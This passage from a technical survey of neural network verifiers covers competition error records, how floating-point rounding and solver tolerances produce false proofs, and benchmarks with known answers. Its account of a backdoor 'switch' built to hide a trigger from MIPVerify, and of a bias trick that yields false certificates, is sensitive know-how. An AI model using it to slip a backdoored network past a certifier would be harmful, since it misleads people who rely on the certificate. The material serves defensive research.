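| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
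| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 759 | 799 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Agate accounts for 955 of the 1,135 errors. Its last-minute bug probably caused most of those 955, since the organisers accepted none of its sat answers. SuperSimple, which also begins with a basic attack, had 1,007 sat answers accepted, so 955 is about as many counterexamples as we would expect Agate to find and the bug to make invalid. Some of the 955 errors could still be false proofs.

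The other twelve tools made 180 errors and gave 24,126 accepted answers. Even if all 180 errors were false proofs, they would make up 1.4% of these tools' unsat answers. This is an upper limit on detected false proofs, and the true number could be higher or lower.

NeuralSAT's errors rose from 5 in 2025, or 17 with the tolerance, to 94 in 2026. The reports for the two years list the same revision of its code. If the listing is accurate, the program did not change, and the extra errors came from new benchmarks, the stricter check on inputs, or both. The rise would then show that one year's record may be a poor guide for a user with different networks. But the listing may be out of date. CORA's entries for 2024 and 2025 also share a revision number, although its developers described different methods in those years.

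nnenum went from no errors to 58. Its developers had changed how it handles convolution layers, to save memory, and added some support for residual connections, which let a signal skip layers. Either change could have introduced a bug, but the new rule for counterexamples could also be responsible. Ladner and colleagues do not say which of the errors were false proofs, for nnenum or for NeuralSAT, SuperSimple and ACT.

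SobolBox answered unsat much less often in 2026, with 204 accepted unsat answers compared with 1,122 the year before, and made only 2 errors. Its developer, Sarthak Das, had added a broader search for extreme outputs and further attacks around the extremes it finds. The program also no longer answers unsat on problems with purely binary inputs and outputs. Its remaining unsat answers are still not proofs, but the competition scores them exactly like PyRAT's. Any answers that NNV and n2v base on their optional probabilistic methods are also not proofs and are scored the same way.

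### Vibecheck's clean record

Vibecheck, which Wehbe and Bak built mostly with the model Opus 4.8, had no recorded errors. It solved only 56 fewer queries than α,β-CROWN, a product of years of research. In the extended track, which had six more benchmarks, it again came second, with 574 points to α,β-CROWN's 600.

A clean record on this scale is evidence against gross faults. If Vibecheck had often dropped cases or swapped upper and lower bounds, it would probably have answered unsat on some queries where other tools had valid counterexamples. But most of those queries did not test its proofs, because Vibecheck found 1,161 counterexamples itself, and a verifier that has a counterexample has nothing to prove. α,β-CROWN had 1,182 sat answers accepted, so on at least 21 queries it received credit for a counterexample and Vibecheck did not. On each of these, Vibecheck either gave no definite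 answer or answered unsat when the counterexample was in the "correct with tolerance" class, which carries no penalty.

The upper limit on the error rate depends heavily on q. If other teams would have refuted every false proof, and errors were independent, then finding no false proofs among 1,947 unsat answers would put the error rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. If they would have refuted only a tenth, the limit rises to about 1.5%. The assumption of independence is generous, because bugs tend to affect many similar queries at once, and the error rate for some other layer type or activation function might be 100%.

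The result is also a single case with an expert in charge. Bak helps organise the competition and had already developed nnenum, so he knew which methods to ask for and how to recognise wrong output. Many of the 2026 benchmarks came from earlier years, and the organisers publish past results, so any team could compare its tool's answers with those of other verifiers before submitting it. Coding agents are well suited to fixing the disagreements this comparison reveals, but it can't reveal a false proof on a query that no other verifier has settled.

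Four tools besides Vibecheck also had no errors, while nnenum, an older tool from Vibecheck's group, had 58 in the same year. The competition therefore gives no reason to think that AI-written verifiers are more or less reliable than others. For now, users have to judge both kinds mainly by their record, although the organisers' longer-term goal is to require a proof with every unsat answer.

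## How rounding inside a verifier produces false proofs

On the disputed competition queries, rounding determined whether an input broke a limit or missed it by about a millionth. Rounding errors inside a verifier can do far more damage. In 2020 and 2021, two research groups used them to obtain proofs of properties that networks did not have. In one case, the verifier failed to detect a backdoor that could change every prediction.

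### How a sum loses a term

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, a sign, and an exponent that sets the scale. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. Just above this, the representable numbers are 2 apart, so 16,777,217 is missing. It lies exactly halfway between its neighbours, and ties are usually rounded to the neighbour whose last stored digit is 0, so 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216 in 32-bit arithmetic.

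The order of the additions therefore matters:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

The rounding error in the first line is only about 6 parts in 100 million. But the subtraction then removes the large part of the sum, leaving an error as big as the correct answer. With 64-bit numbers, which store 53 binary digits, the same thing happens for numbers around 9 × 10¹⁵.

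Suppose a ReLU receives the sum of these three terms and outputs a, and the property requires F = 0.5 − a to be positive. The true value of a is 1, so F is −0.5 and the property fails. A verifier that adds the terms in the first order computes a = 0 and F = 0.5, so it returns unsat.

Smaller numbers cause smaller errors, but even these can put a bound on the wrong side of 0. Say the lower bound on F in one case of a branch-and-bound search is

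1 − 0.00000002 − 1 + 0.00000001.

The correct value is −0.00000001, so the case should stay open. When the verifier evaluates the expression from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic, the first subtraction rounds back to 1 and the final result is +0.00000001. The verifier therefore discards the case, and if the only counterexamples were in it, the answer is a false unsat.

### How a solver's tolerance does the same

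Tolerances in mixed-integer solvers are another source of error. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, the solver by default accepts a constraint violated by up to 10⁻⁶ and treats a variable as a whole number if it is within 10⁻⁵ of one. These tolerances can allow behaviour that the network doesn't have. In the usual ReLU encoding, the constraint a ≤ u·p should force the output a to 0 when the phase variable p is 0. But if the upper limit u is 1,000,000, then p = 0.0000099999 passes as 0 and a can be almost 10. The verifier may then return a false counterexample, which running the network would expose.

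The more dangerous error is a false answer of "infeasible", which a verifier takes as a proof. An example in Gurobi's manual starts from a linear program with 2,172 variables and a known optimum, and changes the units of the variables by random factors. This shouldn't affect the optimum, and with factors of up to 10⁷ the solver still found it, although with warnings. With factors of up to 10⁸, it stopped almost immediately and reported "Infeasible or unbounded model", which was false. Gurobi says this is not a bug, since a fixed tolerance means something different once the units change.

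Stricter tolerances do not reliably prevent false proofs. According to *Feasibility*, a manual page for the modelling software AIMMS, which can use Gurobi, the solver may falsely conclude that a problem is infeasible if the tolerance is too low. Gurobi also treats any coefficient smaller than 10⁻¹³ as 0. A weight of 10⁻¹⁴ on a neuron with the value 10¹⁴ should add 1 to the next layer, but Gurobi would ignore it.

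Gurobi acknowledges in *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* that it can't provide a mathematical proof that a mixed-integer solution is optimal. In *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, Hoen and Gleixner (2024) ask whether, even when the final answer is right, every decision leading to it would hold in exact arithmetic.

### The backdoor that MIPVerify missed

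MIPVerify is a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, defeated it with a handful of neurons that exploit the lost 1 in the sum above. For an input x between 0 and 1, the important neurons are

- A = ReLU(x − 0.5)
- B = ReLU(1 + σA), where σ is below −2
- C = ReLU(ωB − ω + 1), where ω is extremely large

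If x is at most 0.5, A is 0 and B is 1, so C = ω − ω + 1 = 1. If x is even slightly larger, B drops below 1, and ω magnifies the drop so much that C is 0. C therefore acts as a switch, on for the lower half of the inputs and off for the upper half, and it determines the network's label. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last and gets the right answer, but a solver may rearrange the sum. If the solver computes ω + 1 − ω in 64-bit arithmetic with ω above 2⁵³, rounding can remove the 1, so that C appears to be 0 for every input.

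The researchers used MIPVerify to check whether every input gets the same label as x = 0.75. They tried 500 values of σ, each with 17 values of ω between 2⁵⁴ and 2⁷⁰, using Gurobi and two other solvers. Some input got a different label in every case, but MIPVerify never found a counterexample.

Anybody inspecting the network would notice a weight of 2⁵⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁶), so Zombori and colleagues spread ω over 20 or 50 extra layers whose weights multiply to ω. For ω = 2⁵⁴, the typical weight is about 6.5 with 20 layers and 2.1 with 50. MIPVerify still missed the switch in every network with ω above 2⁵⁴, and in more than 92% of those with ω equal to 2⁵⁴.

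They then built the simple version of the switch into an existing classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The switch moves the network's prediction from the correct digit to the next one if the top left pixel, which is 0 in every MNIST image, exceeds 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. MIPVerify had to check all changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, which is enough to trigger the switch, so every test image had a counterexample and the true error rate was 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the classifier without the switch.

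Ordinary attacks could find this backdoor. Projected gradient descent found counterexamples for more than 30% of the images, and another attack found them for more than 90%. A verifier that starts with an attack, as α,β-CROWN does, would probably have returned sat on many of these queries. But when the researchers changed the trigger to a pattern of nine pixels, neither attack found it.

In preliminary tests of other verifiers on the network with the backdoor, nnenum gave false proofs for 180 of 980 images and answered "unknown" for the other 800. Neurify gave false proofs for all 1,000 images tested, but some of its bounds were infinite or undefined, so an ordinary bug may have been partly responsible. ReluVal couldn't process this network, but it found the counterexample in the simple one.

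As a defence, Zombori and colleagues propose randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. The original classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11%. But ω and −ω no longer cancel, and for ω = 2⁵⁴ the difference between them is typically in the millions, so losing the 1 no longer matters. About half the time the difference is negative, which turns the backdoor off permanently. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but the verifier can detect it. On one perturbed copy with a working backdoor, MIPVerify found counterexamples for 98.3% of the test images. Larger changes worked less well, and at one part in a thousand MIPVerify found counterexamples for only 75.85%.

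The researchers suggest that a certifier could approve the perturbed copy instead of the original, because a copy whose backdoor no longer works is safe to use. They offer this defence only against this attack and expect that other attacks are possible. Using more digits in the verifier than in the network is also unreliable, since an attacker could design a network whose own rounding errors trigger the hidden behaviour, and the more precise verifier would miss that behaviour.

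These results are for Gurobi 9.0.2 and MIPVerify 0.2.3. A newer solver may add the terms in another order and give correct answers for these networks, but that wouldn't protect it from a network designed around the new order.

### False proofs for an ordinary network

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify without touching the network's weights. They trained small robust classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and then searched for images with false proofs in three steps:

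1. Take an image that MIPVerify proves robust and dim it until the proof is about to fail. The search ends at a brightness where MIPVerify still answers unsat, but where lowering the brightness factor by less than 10⁻⁷ changes the answer.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the input near this dimmed image at which the correct label wins by the smallest margin.
3. Change small patches of that input by random amounts of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, keeping every change that reduces the margin. If the network's label changes, the proof was false.

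Software can compute a convolution in several ways that round differently, so Jia and Rinard tested five of them on 32 images from each dataset. They succeeded in 82 of 320 attempts, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. The Winograd method, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes. In 18 cases the network already misclassified the input from step 2, so the random changes weren't needed. Jia and Rinard give no running times, but say that MIPVerify took most of the time and was too slow for a larger test.

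Some of these 82 proofs may have been correct for the network in exact arithmetic and false only for the program that runs it. The attack doesn't distinguish the verifier's rounding errors from the network's. Both are equally bad for a user who relies on the program.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses bound propagation, produced no false proofs on the same dimmed images. It proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed ones, because the slack in its relaxation is larger than the rounding errors.

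To get a false proof from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design the network themselves. It takes a 13 × 13 image and has random weights, with biases chosen so that every ReLU in the early layers is always active and the highest possible input to a later neuron, u, is 0. The network's two output scores are u and 10⁻⁷, so the network should always choose the second label, and CROWN proved that it does. But to save time, such verifiers merge layers that are always active into one, and the merged calculation rounds differently from the network. When the network ran layer by layer, rounding errors raised u above 10⁻⁷ for some inputs, and the researchers found such inputs with all five convolution methods. An attacker could also multiply the scores by 10⁷ at the end to make them look like those of a normal classifier.

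### Whether this could happen by accident

Networks with weights of 10¹⁷, or with a neuron balanced exactly at 0, can be criticized as unrealistic, and Zombori and colleagues themselves note that training normally produces weights that tolerate small changes. Jia and Rinard's first attack partly answers this criticism because it targeted normally trained classifiers. But the attack had to query the verifier repeatedly to find a suitable brightness for each image, so its success rate doesn't show how often a randomly chosen photograph would get a false proof.

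*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides better evidence on this. It tests a certifier that bounds how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. The certifier computes in exact arithmetic, so only rounding in the network could cause false certificates. On three normally trained 32-bit image classifiers, a search over all possible inputs found false certificates only for perturbations between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual perturbation sizes, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search around the certified test images found none.

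Murray then added a bias of 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the 9,549 certificates were now provably false. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

These results suggest that rounding in the network will rarely cause a false proof if the network is trained honestly and tested on ordinary images. A branch-and-bound verifier is probably more vulnerable than Murray's certifier, because it does its own rounding and stops splitting a case once the bound is even slightly above 0. Still, an error of 10⁻⁷ can hide only a counterexample that violates the property by about that much. A larger error requires large numbers that cancel, or a solver that fails outright.

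Numerical failures do happen without an attacker. Jia and Rinard cite earlier reports that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave incorrect results on large benchmarks, and that MIPVerify returned undefined values for pruned networks, which have had some of their weights removed. The objection is also irrelevant if the network comes from somebody who wants to deceive the verifier, such as a company that needs a certificate to sell its product.

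Most newer verifiers have not fixed the problem. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.

One simple precaution is to prove robustness for ε = 0.1 and claim it only for ε = 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing. It would probably help against accidental errors of 10⁻⁷, but not against the switch, where the verifier is wrong by 1 and the counterexamples are far from the edge of the allowed set.

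### Rounding outward

The direct remedy is outward rounding, which keeps a lower limit, rounded down, and an upper limit, rounded up, for every number. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 then becomes the interval from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218. Subtracting 16,777,216 leaves the interval from 0 to 2, which contains the correct value, 1. In the first example, the interval for F becomes −1.5 to 0.5, so the verifier can't answer unsat. In the second, the lower bound is about −0.00000005, so the case remains undecided. Outward rounding keeps every bound valid, though rounding errors can still make a bound too loose to be useful.

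Allowing for rounding error prevents false proofs only if the allowance covers every step. ReluVal widened its intervals by a fixed constant, however large the numbers were, and Zombori and colleagues suspected that an attack designed for ReluVal would succeed. They also tested RefinePoly, which combines a mixed-integer solver with DeepPoly, a method designed to be sound in floating-point arithmetic. RefinePoly gave false proofs for 33 of the 980 images with the backdoor.

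Solvers can also use outward rounding by recomputing safe bounds after solving each linear program. Jia and Rinard considered this more practical than exact rational arithmetic, but in 2020 they knew of no one who had applied such solvers to neural networks.

Outward rounding slows verifiers down mainly because it rules out the software that makes them fast. Deep-learning libraries such as PyTorch rely on optimised routines for matrix multiplication, which round to the nearest number and don't keep a lower and an upper limit for each result. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, therefore had to write their own matrix multiplication for GPUPoly, their version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. It uses instructions that round in a chosen direction. Every coefficient became an interval, which doubled the memory GPUPoly needed and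 more than doubled the number of operations. Stored as intervals, the 1.5 billion coefficients in the earlier memory example would take up 12 gigabytes in 32-bit form instead of 6. In 64-bit form they would take up 24, the entire memory of the competition's graphics processor.

GPUPoly is fast even though it accounts for rounding. It proved robustness for a 34-layer network with almost a million neurons in about 34.5 milliseconds, and it was at least 190 times faster than DeepPoly running on ordinary processors. On one MNIST classifier, it took 266 milliseconds per image, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for CROWN-IBP, which runs on graphics processors but ignores rounding. Accounting for rounding explains only part of that difference, because GPUPoly also does a more thorough analysis. It proved 8,885 images robust, while CROWN-IBP proved none.

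The precision of the arithmetic strongly affects how many proofs a verifier can find. When Murray ran GPUPoly on five classifiers in 64-bit arithmetic, it lost no proofs when given an extra allowance for rounding in the network. In 32-bit arithmetic, the intervals widened with every operation and the errors built up from layer to layer. For the MNIST classifier, the share of images both classified correctly and proved robust fell from 97.09% to 90.46%. For the other four classifiers, it fell from between 41% and 75% to 0.02% or less.

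GPUPoly analyses each query without branching, whereas a verifier like α,β-CROWN computes bounds for thousands of cases and improves those bounds repeatedly. Such a verifier might not need outward rounding for all of this work. A poor α or β within the allowed range only loosens a bound, so the verifier could search for good values in fast 32-bit arithmetic. It would recompute the bounds, including those on the hidden neurons, in 64-bit arithmetic with outward rounding only when it was about to discard a case.

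## Testing verifiers on queries whose answers are known

Outward rounding prevents false proofs caused by rounding error, but not those caused by bugs such as a wrong sign, a dropped case or a faulty relaxation. Programmers usually look for such bugs by running a program on inputs whose correct outputs they already know. For verifiers, such inputs are scarce among the hard queries where they matter most, because attacks can't solve these queries and perhaps only one verifier can finish them.

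Researchers have built queries with known answers in two ways. One is to hide a counterexample in a network, which makes sat the right answer and reveals an error in any verifier that answers unsat. The other is to design a network around a short proof, which makes unsat the right answer. Queries of the second type can reveal false alarms and failures to prove, but not false proofs, because unsat is always the correct answer to them.

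### Planting a counterexample that attacks miss

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench by the first method. For each network they drew 20 random inputs, gave each a random label, 0 or 1, and made sure the boxes around the inputs didn't overlap. For ten of the inputs they also chose a point to become the counterexample. Each coordinate of this point differs from the input's by 98% to 100% of ε, so the point lies almost in a corner of the box. The other ten inputs have no planted counterexample, which stops developers from assuming that every answer is sat.

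The network then has to give the wrong label at the planted point and the right label nearly everywhere else in the box. The training loss has one part for each aim. For a planted point, the first part is

max(0, s_right − s_wrong + 0.01),

where s_right and s_wrong are the network's scores for the two labels. This falls to 0 once the wrong label leads by 0.01, so training has no reason to widen the lead. The usual loss for classifiers would keep widening it, and attacks would then find the counterexample more easily. In four test settings, networks trained without this margin loss kept at most 1.2 of their ten counterexamples hidden on average, compared with between 5.8 and 10 for networks trained with it.

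The second part is adversarial training. Each round attacks every box with projected gradient descent and corrects the network on the inputs the attack finds. This alone hid no counterexamples, because correcting the newest input tended to undo earlier corrections. Zhou and colleagues kept a sliding window of the 300 most recent attack inputs for each box and trained on all of them. In the same four settings, an average of between 3.6 and 10 counterexamples stayed hidden with a window of 100 or 300, and none did with a window of 1 or 10.

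After 5,000 rounds, all 260 planted points had become real counterexamples. The researchers then tried much stronger attacks, using projected gradient descent with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and AutoAttack, which combines several methods. They removed the 54 queries for which these attacks found a counterexample, leaving 206 in the test. The 26 networks include fully connected networks, convolutional networks and small vision transformers, and some use the smooth activation functions tanh and sigmoid instead of ReLU. In two networks examined more closely, moving a counterexample by less than a thousandth on average restored the right label, which helps to explain why attacks miss such points.

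### The bugs in three verifiers

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per query: the 2024 competition versions of α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, a version of NeuralSAT, and the 2023 and 2024 versions of Marabou. All except PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave at least one false proof.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a small window over its input and outputs the mean of each window. The stride is the distance the window moves each time. auto_LiRPA, the library that both verifiers use to compute bounds, assumed that the stride equals the width of the window. When it didn't, the library gave wrong bounds without any warning. On one network with nine planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN "proved" all nine queries when it split on neurons and six when it split the input box. NeuralSAT "proved" nine and three. On another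 average-pooling network, with ten planted counterexamples, neither verifier gave a false proof, so a bug can affect a whole type of layer and still not show up on every query. The developers of auto_LiRPA used the test cases to fix the bug, and both verifiers adopted the repair.

The 2023 version of Marabou, which produced the unsound result at the 2023 competition, gave false proofs for 19 of the 20 vision transformer queries and all ten queries on one tanh network. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in how it works with the part of Gurobi that handles quadratic constraints, but the exact cause is still unknown. The 2024 version passed on the tanh network but doesn't support the vision transformers, so these tests can't show whether the fault is gone.

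### How large a bug has to be

A verifier that times out on every query gives no false proofs. The ten ordinary inputs for each network help to identify such cases. α,β-CROWN proved nothing about the ordinary inputs of the tanh networks or the vision transformers, so the absence of false proofs on their planted queries is almost no evidence that it is reliable on those networks. The same is true of PyRAT on average pooling, the layer where two other verifiers failed.

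Zhou and colleagues also measured how sensitive the test is by deliberately adding bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. One bug made the input box and the bounds on hidden neurons too narrow. On four convolutional networks, the first false proof appeared only when the bug had removed between 26% and 50% of the width. Another bug discarded a random share of the new cases during branch and bound, and false proofs appeared only when that share reached between 38% and 45%. The researchers take this as evidence that the benchmark works. It does detect large bugs, but a verifier could lose a third of its cases and still pass on these networks.

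This is probably because a buggy verifier has to finish before it can give a false proof. Each split produces two new cases. If the verifier loses 30% of them at random, 1.4 survive on average, so the list of open cases can keep growing until time runs out. As the loss approaches 50%, the list tends to shrink to nothing, and the verifier answers unsat. To catch smaller bugs, a test needs queries that verifiers can finish but attacks can't solve. This is one reason Zhou and colleagues kept their networks small, with 10 to 75 inputs.

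### Logic formulas written as networks

For his SAT ReLU benchmark, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas and turned each one into a network with a single hidden layer. The correct answers are known because a query has a counterexample exactly when its formula is satisfiable. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes the encoding. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, c + 2v hidden neurons and two outputs. A counterexample must satisfy y₁ ≥ 1, which means that every clause holds, and y₂ ≤ 0, which means that every input is exactly 0 or 1.

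The gadgets from the NP-completeness proof fit this description. Take a formula with one clause, "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The number of conditions met is x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃), and the clause fails only if that number is 0. One suitable network is

y₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)) = 1 − ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂),

y₂ = the sum over the three inputs of ½ − ReLU(½ − xᵢ) − ReLU(xᵢ − ½).

This uses one hidden neuron for the clause and six for the variables. Three inputs show how it works:

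- At (1, 0, 1), y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0, so this is a counterexample and the right answer is sat.
- At (0, 0, 1), the only assignment that breaks the clause, y₁ = 0.
- At (½, ½, ½), y₁ = 1 but y₂ = 1.5, so the second condition rules this input out.

With more clauses, y₁ subtracts one ReLU for each. The unsatisfiable formulas are hard because of the midpoint, where every variable is ½. Each of a clause's three conditions counts as ½ there, for a total of 1.5, so y₁ is 1 for any formula. Only y₂ excludes the midpoint, and the triangle relaxation removes that exclusion by letting each of a variable's two neurons take the value ¼ there instead of 0, which brings y₂ down to 0. With these weights, a verifier that relies on the triangle relaxation therefore can't prove any of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas without branching. If it splits a variable's neurons at x = ½, the condition on y₂ forces that variable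 to be exactly 0 in one case and exactly 1 in the other, so branch and bound becomes a search through truth assignments.

The 2025 results were as follows:

| Verifier | Accepted sat answers (of 50) | Accepted unsat answers (of 50) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 50 | 9 | 0 |
| nnenum | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| NNV | 16 | 2 | 0 |
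| SobolBox | 10 | 0 | 33 |

PyRAT found every counterexample but proved only nine of the unsatisfiable formulas. SobolBox's 33 errors are more likely to be invalid counterexamples than false proofs. If it had answered unsat that often, it would almost certainly have been right about some of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas, but it earned no points on those. A real counterexample here also lies exactly on both limits, so even an input of 0.999 instead of 1 is invalid.

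### Known answers that the competition did not use

SoundnessBench entered the competition in 2025, in a new version with 50 queries. The α,β-CROWN team, which includes some of the original benchmark's authors, proposed it and stated that all 50 answers were sat. Three verifiers scored points on it:

| Verifier | Sat answers | Unsat answers | Score, zero tolerance | Score, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
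| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 84 | 0 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 36 | 0 |

If the proposers are right, all 30 unsat answers were false proofs. Each earned 10 points under zero tolerance because the organisers relied on other teams' counterexamples, which apparently missed a violation by less than a millionth. These 30 answers are among the 433 that changed from right to wrong under the small tolerance, so in that case at least 30 of the 433 were false proofs. Running each network on its planted input would probably have shown whether the answers were false, since the original training method is designed to produce a lead of 0.01, far more than a typical rounding error.

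The CIFAR100 benchmark allows a similar check. About 36 of its 200 queries (18%) had counterexamples, but NNV answered unsat on 190. Even if the ten remaining queries all had counterexamples, at least about 26 of NNV's unsat answers must have been wrong. Under zero tolerance, NNV received no penalty for these answers and placed first on the benchmark, while scoring with the small tolerance identified 19 wrong answers.

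Ladner and colleagues list 60 queries on two networks for the 2026 version of SoundnessBench. CORA entered the benchmark again and had only one error in the whole regular track, so at most one of its SoundnessBench answers counted as wrong. PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Vibecheck also entered and had no errors. These verifiers may have avoided false proofs, but the 0.0001 margin in the 2026 rules could also have hidden some, since the counterexamples behind the 30 false proofs of 2025 would all have fallen within it.

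### Networks with a proof built in

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach, using 225 queries whose correct answer is always unsat. The queries were generated with the paper's framework, VeriStressGT, which has nine methods for constructing robust networks. Most of the methods rely on a fact that is obvious to a person but easily lost in a relaxation.

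One method uses pairs of neurons that receive the same value s but have different biases, b and c, with b larger than c. Because ReLU never decreases, ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative. The score of the right label is a positive constant plus an average of such differences, and all other labels score 0, so the right label always has the highest score. Suppose s lies between −1 and 1, b = 0.1 and c = −0.1. Interval arithmetic puts the first neuron between 0 and 1.1 and the second between 0 and 0.9, which gives a lower bound of −0.9 on their difference. If the constant is 0.5, the lower bound on the right label's score is −0.4, so interval arithmetic cannot prove that this score is always above 0.

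Another method uses two neurons with inputs γ + t and γ − t, where t depends on the network's input and γ is a small positive number. These inputs always add up to 2γ, so the larger is at least γ. A relaxation that treats the neurons separately allows both outputs to be 0.

A third method makes the network constant on the box. The function t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β) equals t for every x between α and β. Applying it to each input reduces the box to a single point, which then passes through a second network of up to 50 layers. Four of the five verifiers tested proved all of these queries, in less than six seconds on average, despite the extra layers.

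Of the 225 labels that Troxell and colleagues describe as analytically proven, 172 come from short mathematical arguments and 53 have weaker support. For 31 of those 53, they used a mixed-integer solver to calculate the smallest input change that alters the network's label, then set ε between 50% and 99.999% of that distance. These labels depend on a solver that has tolerances of its own. The other 22 are for networks that use powers instead of ReLUs. For each of these queries, they searched the box from 50 random starting points for an input that changes the network's label and kept the query if they found none, which is no stronger evidence than a failed attack.

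With 600 seconds per query on a server with 32 processor cores, the results were:

| Verifier | Proved | False alarms | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms to tolerances. Several verifiers answered sat when ε was 99.9% of the calculated distance. If that distance is 0.001, the nearest real counterexample lies a millionth outside the box, and Gurobi's default tolerance is also a millionth. A strict check of the input would reject such a counterexample. At 99.999%, the gap would be a hundred times smaller, and it would no longer be clear whether the verifier or the label was wrong.

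The failures to prove are more informative because they differ a lot between methods. PyRAT proved all 14 queries built from pairs that add up to 2γ, while NeuralSAT proved six and Marabou two. On the 31 queries near the exact distance, NeuralSAT proved 27 and α,β-CROWN 19. To explain such differences, Troxell and colleagues calculate five measures of difficulty for each query, including the share of neurons with an uncertain phase and how much precision interval arithmetic loses. In one group of queries, the network behaved almost like a single linear function wherever they sampled it, yet verifiers slowed down as the interval bounds got looser. A developer who sees this should probably work on the relaxation before the branching rule.

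### A bug that robust queries could not reveal

The most serious fault that Troxell and colleagues found was a false unsat, which none of the 225 queries could have exposed. They found it using a separate set of networks, with ε set larger than the exact distance so that a counterexample existed.

If a classifier has labels A, B and C, and A is correct, a counterexample is an input for which B or C scores higher than A. The verifier checked B and C in turn in a preliminary step that used mixed-integer programming, but it apparently kept only the last result. It therefore returned unsat if B could score higher than A but C could not. Checking C before B would have given the right answer. The corrected verifier returns sat as soon as one possibility is feasible and unsat only when it has ruled out all of them. The developers approved the fix quickly. The paper withholds the verifier's name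 because of double-blind review.

SoundnessBench would also have missed this bug, which occurs only when there are at least two wrong labels to check. The benchmark's original networks have only two labels, so there is only one wrong label to check.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

Both benchmarks are public, so developers can keep correcting a verifier until it passes. The competition version of SoundnessBench is especially easy to tune for because its description states that every answer is sat, so a tool that recognised the benchmark could be set never to answer unsat on it. An evaluator can avoid this by training new networks and keeping them private. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, between four and ten counterexamples stayed hidden in an average-pooling network and between eight and ten in a vision transformer.

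Planted counterexamples also become less useful as attacks improve. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample for every query in the 2025 version, so those queries didn't test its proofs. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking the planted counterexamples against every new attack that a verifier adopts, and using that attack in training if it finds them.

The small synthetic networks are harder to replace. Zhou and colleagues compare them to fuzzing, in which programmers test software with large numbers of simple, artificial inputs. The comparison is fair for mistakes in logic such as the average-pooling bug, which doesn't depend on the size of the network. It works less well for faults that appear only at scale, such as errors in dividing a large matrix between processors or rounding errors that build up over many layers.

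Even for mistakes in logic, the tests can check only the code they run. One of the bugs appeared only with a particular stride, and the other only when several wrong labels came in a particular order. SoundnessBench doesn't include most of the operations that α,β-CROWN supports, and each operation can be combined with different splitting rules and solver settings. These benchmarks are therefore most useful as a routine check after each change to the code, which is also how Zhou and colleagues suggest using theirs.

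## Comparing verifiers with each other and with the network itself

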